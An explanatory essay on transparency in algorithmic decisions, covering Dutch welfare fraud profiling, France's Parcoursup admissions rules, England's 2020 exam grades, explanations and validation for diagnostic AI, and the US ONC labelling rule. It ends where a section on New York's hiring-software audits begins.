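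A simple game shows how you can prove something without revealing the facts behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without saying which is red. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. The agency's proof uses more complicated mathematics, but it also makes successful cheating extremely unlikely.

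### What the proof leaves out

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not show that a rule is good policy. Suppose the agency's rule secretly gave 25 points to anyone born abroad. If the agency applied the rule to everyone, every proof that it had done so would still be valid, including the one given to the person in file 60.

They add that similar techniques can prove that a rule ignores a characteristic such as race. This would rule out the points for a foreign birthplace, but a rule that ignores a characteristic can still be biased. The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check ignored nationality and was still biased against non-Western applicants.

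The proof also doesn't show that the agency's data are accurate. If a clerk had recorded someone's savings twice, the agency could correctly apply its rule to the wrong amount. Nor would the proof cover what people did after the automated selection. In SyRI, analysts chose which of the potential hits to investigate, and no calculation could prove that they had used the same standard for everyone.

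For these reasons, sealing SyRI's rule would not have satisfied the court in The Hague. The judges needed to know whether the indicators worked and whom they disadvantaged, and a proof that the government had applied them consistently would not have shown either.

### Showing everything to an inspector

De Laat concludes that oversight bodies need full access to the system and that, for now, only they should have it. He starts from the position that institutions should disclose everything to the public, then considers four objections. Disclosure could expose private data, help people game the system, weaken a company's competitive position, or reveal models that hardly anyone can understand.

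These bodies would see how an institution collects its data, builds its model and uses the results. De Laat thinks it makes little sense to inspect just one of these stages, since prejudice in the data can end up in the model. For instance, an inspector who saw only Smart Check's list of inputs would not have known that the training data contained far more faulty applications than the city normally received. De Laat also wants institutions to prefer understandable models, even if they are less accurate.

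An inspector could have examined SyRI's water threshold, if it had one, without helping the couple with the empty flat. But the public would have had to trust the inspector. Kroll warns that information given to a court or regulator can leak, and that sceptics may remain unconvinced. Sceptics have good reason to doubt an inspector who works closely with the agency, as SyRI's advisory group did.

Amsterdam's work with the journalists shows how outsiders can inspect a system without seeing private files. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city not to invent the results. They saw no sign that it did, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. An official inspector with a legal right to see the records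 would not have to take the agency's results on trust.

Sealing the rule could also reduce how much the public has to take on trust. An inspector could examine the sealed rule in private, test it on different groups, and announce whether it was acceptable. The agency's proofs would then show that it had used the rule the inspector approved, though people would still have to trust the inspector's judgment about fairness.

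### Current Dutch rules and registers

Dutch authorities may still use risk profiles, but the legal basis is disputed. After the EU court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the government's lawyers advised that selecting someone for an extra check on the basis of a profile would probably fall under the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. No Dutch law specifically permitted it. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, reports that the data protection authority took a more permissive view in October 2024. It advised that authorities could use risk profiles without a special law if they met five conditions:

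- They have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They regularly check whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The profile affects a person only after meaningful human involvement.
- It has no other significant automatic effects.
- The people concerned can find out enough about the profiling.

The cabinet accepted this advice. Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, considers it questionable, partly because the European Convention on Human Rights imposes further requirements. The SyRI judgment supports this concern because it rested on the Convention, not on whether SyRI made automated decisions under the GDPR.

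The Netherlands also has a national Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe systems they are developing, are using or have stopped using. Entries can include a system's purpose, its data, the role of employees and any assessment of its risks, but some are less complete than others. One entry, last updated in April 2026, describes a tool still in development and leaves the impact assessment field blank. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be registered with the European Commission.

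The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes Smart Check, shows the value and limits of a register. It lists the kinds of data the model used, such as income, assets and previous benefits, and states that an employee made the final decision. An applicant could learn that the city had used an algorithm and what sort of information to check. The entry omits the weights and the cut-off of 0.56, so it would be little help to someone trying to game the model or recalculate a score.

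In the entry, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still states as fact what it hoped before the live test. It claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and is better than employees at recognising applications worth investigating. It also still promises to assess the new method after the trial. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned Smart Check because of the trial's results.

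## University places in France: publishing the rule and the code

French law requires public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms they use to decide about people, which is more than a general description like Amsterdam's register entry. The French state has also published the code that distributes university places, so anyone can check how it matches applicants with courses. It is much harder to judge whether the rankings behind those matches are acceptable, because the teachers who run each course rank its applicants, and parliament exempted those rankings from the usual rules on algorithms.

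### From a lottery to a ranking

Until 2017, French school leavers applied through a website called APB (Admission post-bac), which could draw lots when a course had too many applicants. Nearly 170 courses relied on this, according to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Few rules are easier to understand than a lottery, and it gives everyone in the draw the same chance. But it takes no account of who is ready for the course, and the text calls the system "unequal and unjust".

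Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. About 980,000 people used it in 2025 to apply to nearly 25,000 courses, report Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a short parliamentary inquiry by two members of the Assemblée. They describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. Applicants list the courses they want, without putting them in order, and Parcoursup sends each course the files of its applicants.
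2. A committee at each course ranks the applicants by criteria it has chosen, without seeing where else they applied. Committees may have thousands of files, so they generally use "local algorithms", for example to make a first selection.
3. Parcoursup adjusts the rankings slightly to meet quotas, such as a minimum share of scholarship holders.
4. It offers places in the order of each ranking. Applicants can accept an offer, hold it while they wait for a better one, or refuse it, and any place they give up goes to the next person on the list.

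The state publishes the rules for the last two steps, so people can debate the quotas, which affect many applicants. In 2025, about 17,000 scholarship holders got into courses that probably would not have made them an offer without the quotas, according to *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) by Roussel, Blaise and colleagues, who sit on the independent ethics committee that parliament set up to monitor Parcoursup.

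### Three applicants and two courses

Suppose a law course and an economics course have one place each. Amina, Bruno and Chloé apply to both. Amina and Bruno prefer law, and Chloé would take either. The economics committee ranks applicants by mathematics marks. The law committee ranks them by average mark out of 20, but may also add a point for those from certain schools, including Bruno's.

| Applicant | Law score without the bonus | Law score with the bonus | Economics score |
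|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14 |
| Bruno | 14.4 | 15.4 | 16 |
| Chloé | 13.8 | 13.8 | 15 |

Without the bonus, the law course makes its first offer to Amina, who accepts. The economics course makes its first offer to Bruno, who accepts because the law place is taken, which leaves Chloé without a place.

With the bonus, both courses make their first offer to Bruno. He chooses law, so the economics place goes to Chloé, and Amina gets no place.

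| Law committee's rule | Law place | Economics place | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark only | Amina | Bruno | Chloé |
| Average mark plus school bonus | Bruno | Chloé | Amina |

The matching code is identical and works correctly in both cases. A programmer could read every line without learning that the bonus exists, because the code receives the law committee's ranking as a finished list. The bonus even determines Chloé's outcome, although she ranks last in law with or without it.

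The bonus might be defensible. It corrects an unfairness if teachers at Bruno's school mark a point lower than teachers elsewhere, but creates one if the committee simply likes the school's reputation. People outside the committee can argue about which it is only if they know about the bonus.

### What French law requires

A public body that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, even partly, must say so in the decision. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. The person can then ask how the algorithm worked in their case, and the body has to explain in an intelligible form:

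- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it used and where they came from
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations it carried out

This is more than an American lender has to disclose, and Amina could learn about the bonus from the third item.

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council added a limit on officials' use of machine learning. Officials must understand an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail to a person how they applied it to them, so they may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. They may still use a model that learned its rule from data if they approve each new version. The limit also doesn't apply when the algorithm is only one basis for the decision.

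University admissions have their own disclosure rules. Under the 2018 law that created Parcoursup, a university meets its duties by telling applicants that they may ask for the criteria, the method and the educational reasons behind a decision. In 2019 the highest administrative court held that only applicants could ask, and only after the decision on their own application. The student union UNEF challenged this exemption from the general rules, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it with one condition in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020).

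The Council accepted that parliament could protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, which helps keep teachers independent. It noted that applicants see the general criteria before they apply, and that a committee may not leave the decision entirely to an algorithm. But it found that withholding the criteria from everyone else after the admissions round is over would go too far, so each institution must then publish the criteria it used and state to what extent it used algorithms.

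Both sides claimed the ruling as a victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of opacity and took the ruling to mean that the algorithms themselves would become public. In the ministry's press release (MESRI, 2020), the higher education minister welcomed a decision that "validates" the way committees examine files. The minister's reading was closer to the text, because the ruling obliges a course to publish its criteria but not the formula that combines them.

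Amina can ask the law committee how it weighted its criteria and whether it added any of its own, but only after it has refused her. A journalist who wants to know how many law courses give a school bonus has to rely on whatever the courses include in their reports.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when teachers discuss a difficult file. It is weaker for a formula that a committee settles before opening any file, because publishing the formula would not reveal what anyone said about an applicant. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government has insisted that teachers, not an algorithm, decide on offers, and that they examine every file before ranking it. This is hard to reconcile with Courbon and Gumbs's finding that committees generally use formulas to pre-select applicants.

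### What the auditors found

In February 2020, shortly before the ruling, the Cour des comptes, which audits public spending, published its own review of Parcoursup, for which it had deciphered some 15,000 local algorithms, according to SNESUP (2020), a union of university staff. Some committees had taken the applicant's school into account, as in the example. AEF info's *Parcoursup* (2020) reports that the ministry's standard ranking tool did not provide for this and that France's rights ombudsman had criticised the practice. The auditors suggested hiding the school's name and having Parcoursup calculate how far each school's marks differ from its pupils' results in the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam. This would keep the defensible part of the bonus, the correction for differences in marking, without favouring particular schools for other reasons.

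The auditors also found that 99% of Parcoursup's source code was still closed and that the open part was of limited use for understanding how applicants got their places, as quoted in Mediapart's *La Cour des comptes dénonce l'opacité de Parcoursup* (2020). *Audit du code source de Parcoursup par la Cour des comptes* (Fermigier, 2020) reports that they rated the quality of the code they audited as mediocre, with a high level of risk.

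Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, call the transparency of the national algorithm total. Both verdicts can be right, because the auditors counted the code of the whole application, while the ethics committee meant only the matching rules. But the committee also complains that the ministry has never published the code that orders the results when a pupil searches Parcoursup for a course, which it does partly at random when there is a tie. A course on the fifth page of results may lose applicants before anybody ranks them.

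The auditors called for every course to publish its local algorithm. In an answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said that the law allows committees to withhold these algorithms and that courses publish more than 11,000 reports a year.

Roussel and colleagues looked for those reports in the 2025 round and found them for 73% of courses. Another 3% of courses were too new to have one, and 12% were apprenticeships that take anyone with an employer's contract. The remaining 12% had no report and no explanation. Of the courses that should have had a report, about one in seven had not published one, five years after the Constitutional Council required it. The committee wants the ministry to penalise the courses that didn't publish.

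The reports that exist vary in detail. For selective courses, none of the information shows which simple criteria the admissions committee used to reject applicants, although the ministry's guidance expressly asks for them. The ethics committee has made recommendations about this for eight years.

Applicants now get much better information about their chances. One popular law course shows that it regularly made offers to pupils with an average above 14 and rarely to those with 12. Applicants used Parcoursup's admission simulator 14.5 million times in the latest round. This information helps people decide where to apply, but it describes the results of past rankings, not the rule. Amina could see that her average of 15 was usually enough for law, so being refused would puzzle her even more.

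In February 2026 Courbon and Gumbs recommended that courses publish their local algorithms, state at what stage they use them, and display any criterion that eliminates applicants. Their 51 proposals also include removing the school's name from applicants' files (AFP, *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire*, 2026). On 2 March Corbière Naminzo, Bacchi and other senators introduced a bill against Parcoursup's discriminatory effects (*Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre les effets discriminatoires de Parcoursup*, 2026). The refusal criteria were still missing when the ethics committee reported in April.

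### England's exam grades in 2020

England used a single rule for everyone, and it lasted only a few days. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, calculated grades instead. Teachers ranked the students in each subject, and Ofqual assigned grades based mainly on the results of the school's earlier students.

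Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students usually got an A, and 20 students are taking the subject this year. The two students their teachers ranked highest get an A. The third gets a B, even if her teachers expected an A and she would have earned one in the exam. The real method also adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, but the third student's grade still depended heavily on the results of students who had left the school before her. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades.

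Pamuk reports in *Beyond Transparency* that almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and that good students at large state schools lost the most. Ofqual published its method in a report of more than 300 pages on the day the results came out. Students protested, and four days later the government withdrew the calculated grades. Each student then got the grade their teachers had estimated, or the calculated grade if it was higher. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their posts.

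Pamuk, a political theorist, points out that the method was properly authorised, followed fixed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People objected that it once again favoured private schools. They could make that argument because the government had explained that it was trying to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, and they could see who had lost out as a result.

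Students would probably have been furious without any report, so the case doesn't prove that disclosure led to the grades being withdrawn. Ofqual had also consulted the public on its plans that spring and gone ahead with them. The explanation gave angry students a specific rule to object to. A French applicant refused by ten committees has no single rule to object to, because each committee may have used a different one.

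### Publishing the case for a rule

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) sets out what an institution should publish if people are to judge its rule. The institution should state the rule's goal, how the designers made that goal measurable, and how well the rule achieves it. It should also prove that it applies the rule consistently, which it can do with cryptographic proofs even if the rule is secret.

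Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. The goal is to prevent an attack without disrupting the match. The designers might decide that turning away an innocent fan is as bad as letting in a terrorist, and train the software to make as few mistakes as possible. A security expert would immediately object, even without knowing how the software compares two faces.

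Eight years after the 2018 law, the public still can't tell whether ranking applicants through Parcoursup achieves its purpose, and no source code could show this. One goal of the law was to help more students succeed at university. Before the reform, 42% of first-year students on ordinary degree courses moved up to the second year, compared with about 49% in 2022 and 2023. But Roussel and colleagues warn that the later figures include some health students whom the earlier ones left out, and Courbon and Gumbs conclude that failure rates have not improved.

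Loi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that if a rule is justified and an institution applies it consistently, every decision that follows is justified, even when the prediction behind it turns out to be wrong. They borrow this idea from John Rawls, who held that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions. On this view, a hospital that assigns a scarce treatment by lottery may not make an exception for the head physician's son. For the same reason, they find models that keep changing problematic when the stakes are high, and want institutions to announce any change and justify it by a considerable improvement. The Constitutional Council's limit requires only that officials control and approve the change.

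This works for errors that nobody could have avoided, such as a committee's failure to foresee which applicants will fall ill or lose interest. It doesn't work if a clerk has mistyped Amina's average as 13. Loi and colleagues say they are writing for people who judge a system impartially, not for one person with a complaint, though Amina may be both.

Pamuk wants information that is normative, systemic and easy for the public to understand. It should explain why officials consider the whole system right and how it affects different groups. Pamuk thinks officials should defend the target they chose, how well the system meets it, and who gains and loses.

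Pamuk worries about power. Amina might learn from a counterfactual explanation that half a mark more would have won her the law place. She would then blame her marks and overlook the bonus. If technical details are published instead, most people need an expert to interpret them, and that expert may work for the firm that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about software that helps decide which families to investigate for child abuse, releasing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk complains that the county never defended its choices in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

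Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that whoever designs the criteria for thousands of decisions is in effect making a regulation. An American agency that wants a new regulation normally has to publish a draft with its data and reasoning, invite comments, answer the main criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. A court can overturn the regulation if the reasoning is arbitrary.

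Much of this is possible even with a model that nobody can read, because its designers can still answer Kroll's questions about how they built and tested it. But they cannot read through the rule beforehand and imagine where it will go wrong. The French committees do not have that excuse if their local algorithms are simple formulas like the one in the example.

### Whether anyone would read it

Few people read draft regulations, and even fewer would read 25,000 course reports. Strandburg cites research on eight American rules in which two of the agencies received no comments from individual citizens. Another study, of three other rules, found that individuals sent between 72% and 99% of the comments, but nearly all of the individuals' comments on two of those rules were form letters.

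Strandburg's best reply is that writing an explanation does some good before anyone reads it. A committee that adds one point for pupils from twelve particular schools would have to give a reason. Some committees would find that they couldn't, and would drop the bonus. This only works if the committee expects that somebody might check, which is a reason to take the missing reports seriously.

Publication can also be useful when only a few people read what is published. Most English students presumably never opened Ofqual's report, and most French applicants have never read the Constitutional Council's ruling, which exists because one student union went to court. Strandburg notes that citizens' groups tend to send more sophisticated comments than individuals do. Pamuk's concern about experts applies to these groups too, but a student union, unlike a software contractor, at least answers to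 students.

The 14.5 million simulations suggest that people read information about their own chances. A course could put its criteria, their weights and any automatic grounds for refusal on the page where applicants already look up their odds. This would carry little risk of gaming, since the surest way for pupils to raise their marks is to learn more, although some might choose easier subjects or a school the course favours.

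Better-off families would still make more use of the information. Courbon and Gumbs report that anxious parents increasingly hire private coaches to guide their children through Parcoursup. Publishing the criteria would give those coaches more information to use, but pupils without a coach would get for free some of what coaches now charge for.

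## Diagnosis with AI: explanations or evidence that the system works

A published admissions formula lets people argue about whether the rule is acceptable. A doctor reading an AI system's diagnosis has to decide whether to rely on it for a current patient. The doctor can overrule the system and should do so when it is wrong, so a useful disclosure would help the doctor tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. An explanation of each diagnosis might do this, and so might evidence of how often the system has been right about similar patients.

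### Whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested using explanations to reduce the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they worked.

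The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working properly. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

All participants judged two patients without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. For six more patients, they also saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased model for the other three. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

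| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered about two of the lost percentage points, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

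According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density doesn't indicate whether someone has pneumonia, so a clinician who recognised that the model was using it should have ignored the model's diagnosis.

The participants judged written cases and had no time to become familiar with the model. Half of the predictions they saw came from a biased model, which would be unacceptable in a real product. The size of the loss may therefore be different on a hospital ward. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups at random.

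### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map is a feature attribution in which the inputs are parts of an image. A common method, Grad-CAM, works on neural networks that detect many visual patterns and record how strongly each one appears in each area. The method calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if a pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the result as that pattern's weight, w. It then adds up the patterns in each area:

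heat = w₁ × (strength of pattern 1) + w₂ × (strength of pattern 2) + …

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch low in one lung, with a heart monitor wire crossing it. One model responds to the cloudiness with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5. Another responds to the wire with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1. Multiplied together, these give a heat of 2 in both cases, so the doctor sees the same red area. The first model may have found a sign of pneumonia, while the second may only have learned that patients with these wires tend to be sicker.

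Even if the doctor knew that the model had responded to the cloudiness, the model's conclusion could still be wrong, because fluid from heart failure can also make a lung look cloudy. The heat map shows where the evidence was, but the doctor needs to know whether that evidence supports pneumonia more than heart failure.

An odd heat map does not always mean a wrong answer. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly. In 93 of them the model had focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in nine it had responded to artifacts in the image. The review covered only correct answers, so it could not show whether heat maps for wrong answers looked different. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) warns that the main factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap.

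A reassuring heat map can also mislead. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* (2024) describes growing concern that heat maps make people too confident that a model does not use features it should ignore. In that project, the concern was that a model meant to assess heart size might instead rely on pacemakers and other implants.

### Where explanations have helped

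Research since the Michigan experiment has found more benefits from explanations, but seldom better diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons always saw the heat map last, it might have come from looking at the scan again.

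Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to differ for the model to change its answer, did better than two types of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though the participants were not medical experts. In a third study, 97 clinicians said in a survey that they found heat maps understandable and trusted them. Understanding and trust are advantages if the model is good, but a doctor who puts more trust in a biased model is likely to make more mistakes, and a survey of opinions cannot detect that.

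The best evidence for explanations comes from people looking for faults in a model. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* (2022) reports that researchers found models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had relied on markers, annotations and the borders of the image. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The prediction may have been accurate, since priests visit the dying, but it would fail in a hospital where priests visited every patient.

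Explanations can also expose an error about one patient. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (2026) describes a 74-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat who arrived at hospital short of breath. A model rated his risk as moderate, but within six hours he needed an emergency procedure to restore his heart rhythm. LIME, the method that approximates a model near one person's data, showed that the model had given a lot of weight to the time of his admission and too little to his racing heart and an abnormal blood test. The model's overall accuracy of 92% had hidden this fault.

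"Time of admission" is a much clearer warning than a red patch over some bones on a heat map. Anyone can see that time of admission isn't a symptom, whereas a doctor first has to work out what the patch represents. This may be partly why explanations have done better at finding faults in models that use named measurements. Developers also have time to study hundreds of cases, unlike a doctor on a night shift.

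### Testing the system instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or mistaken, so London prefers careful tests of whether a system works to a plausible explanation of how it works.

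Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam applied a similar argument to explanation methods in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They pointed out that a doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and people tend to guess something sensible. They argued that these methods can help developers find faults but cannot justify confidence in an individual decision. They wanted hospitals to insist instead on thorough validation, testing a system on patients it did not learn from, including patients at other hospitals.

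The Michigan results support this view, but a system's measured accuracy is an average over many patients, and the doctor has to decide about one. Suppose a system is right about pneumonia 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 patients, they will disagree about 26. The system will be right about 18 of those and the doctor about eight. A doctor who always defers to the system will do better than one who never does, but will abandon a correct diagnosis in almost a third of their disagreements, and cannot tell from the 90% figure which ones those are.

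The system's confidence can help here. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared doctors with a model that looked for a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and the doctors were more accurate when the model was unsure. Letting the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to a doctor worked better than using either alone. For this, the doctor needs only the model's confidence score, provided developers have checked that the model is wrong more often when the score is low.

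### The reasons a patient needs

Defenders of explanation reply that medicine requires reasons as well as results. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) argues that doctors need to understand the basis of a recommendation before they will trust it with a patient's life. Patients also have to consent to treatment, and knowing only that the system is right 90% of the time gives them little help in deciding.

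Some philosophers accept that doctors and patients need reasons but deny that they need the system's reasons. How an algorithm reached a recommendation is separate from what makes it correct. Suppose a system advises an old man against a major operation, partly because of his postcode, where many people live alone. The advice is correct because he also lives alone and would have nobody to look after him during a long recovery, and because he would rather have a shorter time at home than a longer one in a nursing home.

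An accurate explanation of the advice would not help the patient decide, and it would mention his postcode, which he might reasonably find insulting. The reasons to follow the advice are that he lives alone and wants to stay at home, and his doctor can check both by asking him.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra care used expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Hospitals could have known exactly how it calculated expected spending without learning whether spending was the right thing to predict.

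These philosophers propose adding a second program that generates an argument for the first one's recommendation, even if the argument doesn't match how the first program reached it. The danger is that it could generate a convincing argument for bad advice. They answer that any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false fact or a faulty step, which an expert has a chance of spotting. A written argument may well be easier to check than a heat map, but the Michigan clinicians failed to spot irrelevant evidence, which is a reason not to count on experts catching the error.

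They also go too far in claiming that a good justification makes it unnecessary to explain how the algorithm works. In the case of the man with the irregular heartbeat, a second program might have written a plausible defence of "moderate risk" from his other results. A careful doctor could have noticed that the defence ignored his racing heart. But only an explanation of how the model worked would have shown that it used the admission time, which could distort its ratings of other patients too.

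When a patient is deciding whether to consent, the doctor is usually a better source of reasons than either program, because the doctor can examine the patient and ask what matters to them. The doctor still needs to know how far to trust the system.

### Matching the system to the patient

One way to answer that question for a particular patient is to use the system's test results. The developer states what the system is for, which patients' data it was trained on, how accurate it is for different groups, and where it is known to fail. The doctor or the hospital then uses this information to check whether the system suits the patient.

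Suppose a developer tests a system for diagnosing respiratory failure on 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| 80 and over | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

If a hospital's doctors are right about 73% of patients in both age groups, the overall figure makes the system look better than the doctors, but the breakdown by age shows that they should rely on their own judgement for an 84-year-old. If a model confused old bones with pneumonia, the error would probably show up in a table like this, and nobody would have to interpret a red patch.

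The table also has limits. With only 100 older patients in the test, the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. The 84-year-old may also have a pacemaker and an unusual illness, and the developer is unlikely to have tested the system on enough people with the same combination. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether figures like these would have protected the clinicians in their study.

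*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) offers doctors seven questions to ask about a clinical AI tool, including whether its developers studied patients like the doctor's own, what decision the tool is meant to change, exactly what it predicts, and what happens when it is wrong. Asking what it predicts could have exposed the use of spending as a substitute for need.

A hospital could also test how its own staff use the system, including when it misleads them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a good way to do this. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations for an AI's suggested insulin doses with false ones by shuffling which factor went with which effect. If doctors become just as confident with false explanations as with real ones, the explanations are raising their confidence without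 helping them judge the suggested dose.

### The American labelling rule

For a short time, the United States required developers to supply much of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. In January 2024, it published a rule revising its requirements for decision-support tools (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes".

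Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what the label had to disclose, including who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, the data it had learned from, and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The labelling duty applied only to predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains, so a hospital that bought a tool separately could not count on getting a label.

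In December 2025, less than a year after developers began supplying these labels, often called model cards, ONC proposed abolishing them. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. In October 2026 it settled on removing 14, but it still abolished the labels, effective 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the duties to manage risk and keep the information up to date. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from abolishing the labels.

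ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. That is a good reason to doubt that labels improve bedside decisions, and no experiment like the Michigan one has shown that they do. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out the real readers were the hospital teams that buy AI tools and monitor their safety. If a team learns that a tool performs badly for people over 80, it can refuse to buy it or switch it off for those patients, so doctors don't have to look anything up while treating them.

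ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic raises the objection that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. A 2016 law exempts software that meets several conditions, one of which is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. An explanation can therefore help a tool avoid a review in which the FDA might have asked for evidence that it works. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so an X-ray model like the one in the Michigan experiment would still count as a device.

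Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and demand it again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group may be able to do this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably no staff with time to review the information.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff overrule a tool. Its example comes from a Medicare trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. For a diagnostic tool, the hospital would also need to record what each patient turned out to have, because a doctor who overrules the tool may be the one who is wrong.

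## Screening job applicants: group audits, and reasons written by language models

Accuracy figures for separate groups can show a hospital that a diagnostic tool fails older patients. New York City requires employers to publish comparable figures about hiring software, because a rejected applicant cannot tell from their own case whether the software favours men or white people. Some employers now use language models to read CVs. These models can write a fluent reason for every rejection, but establishing whether that reason influenced the result is much harder.

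### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion. The city enacted it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms.

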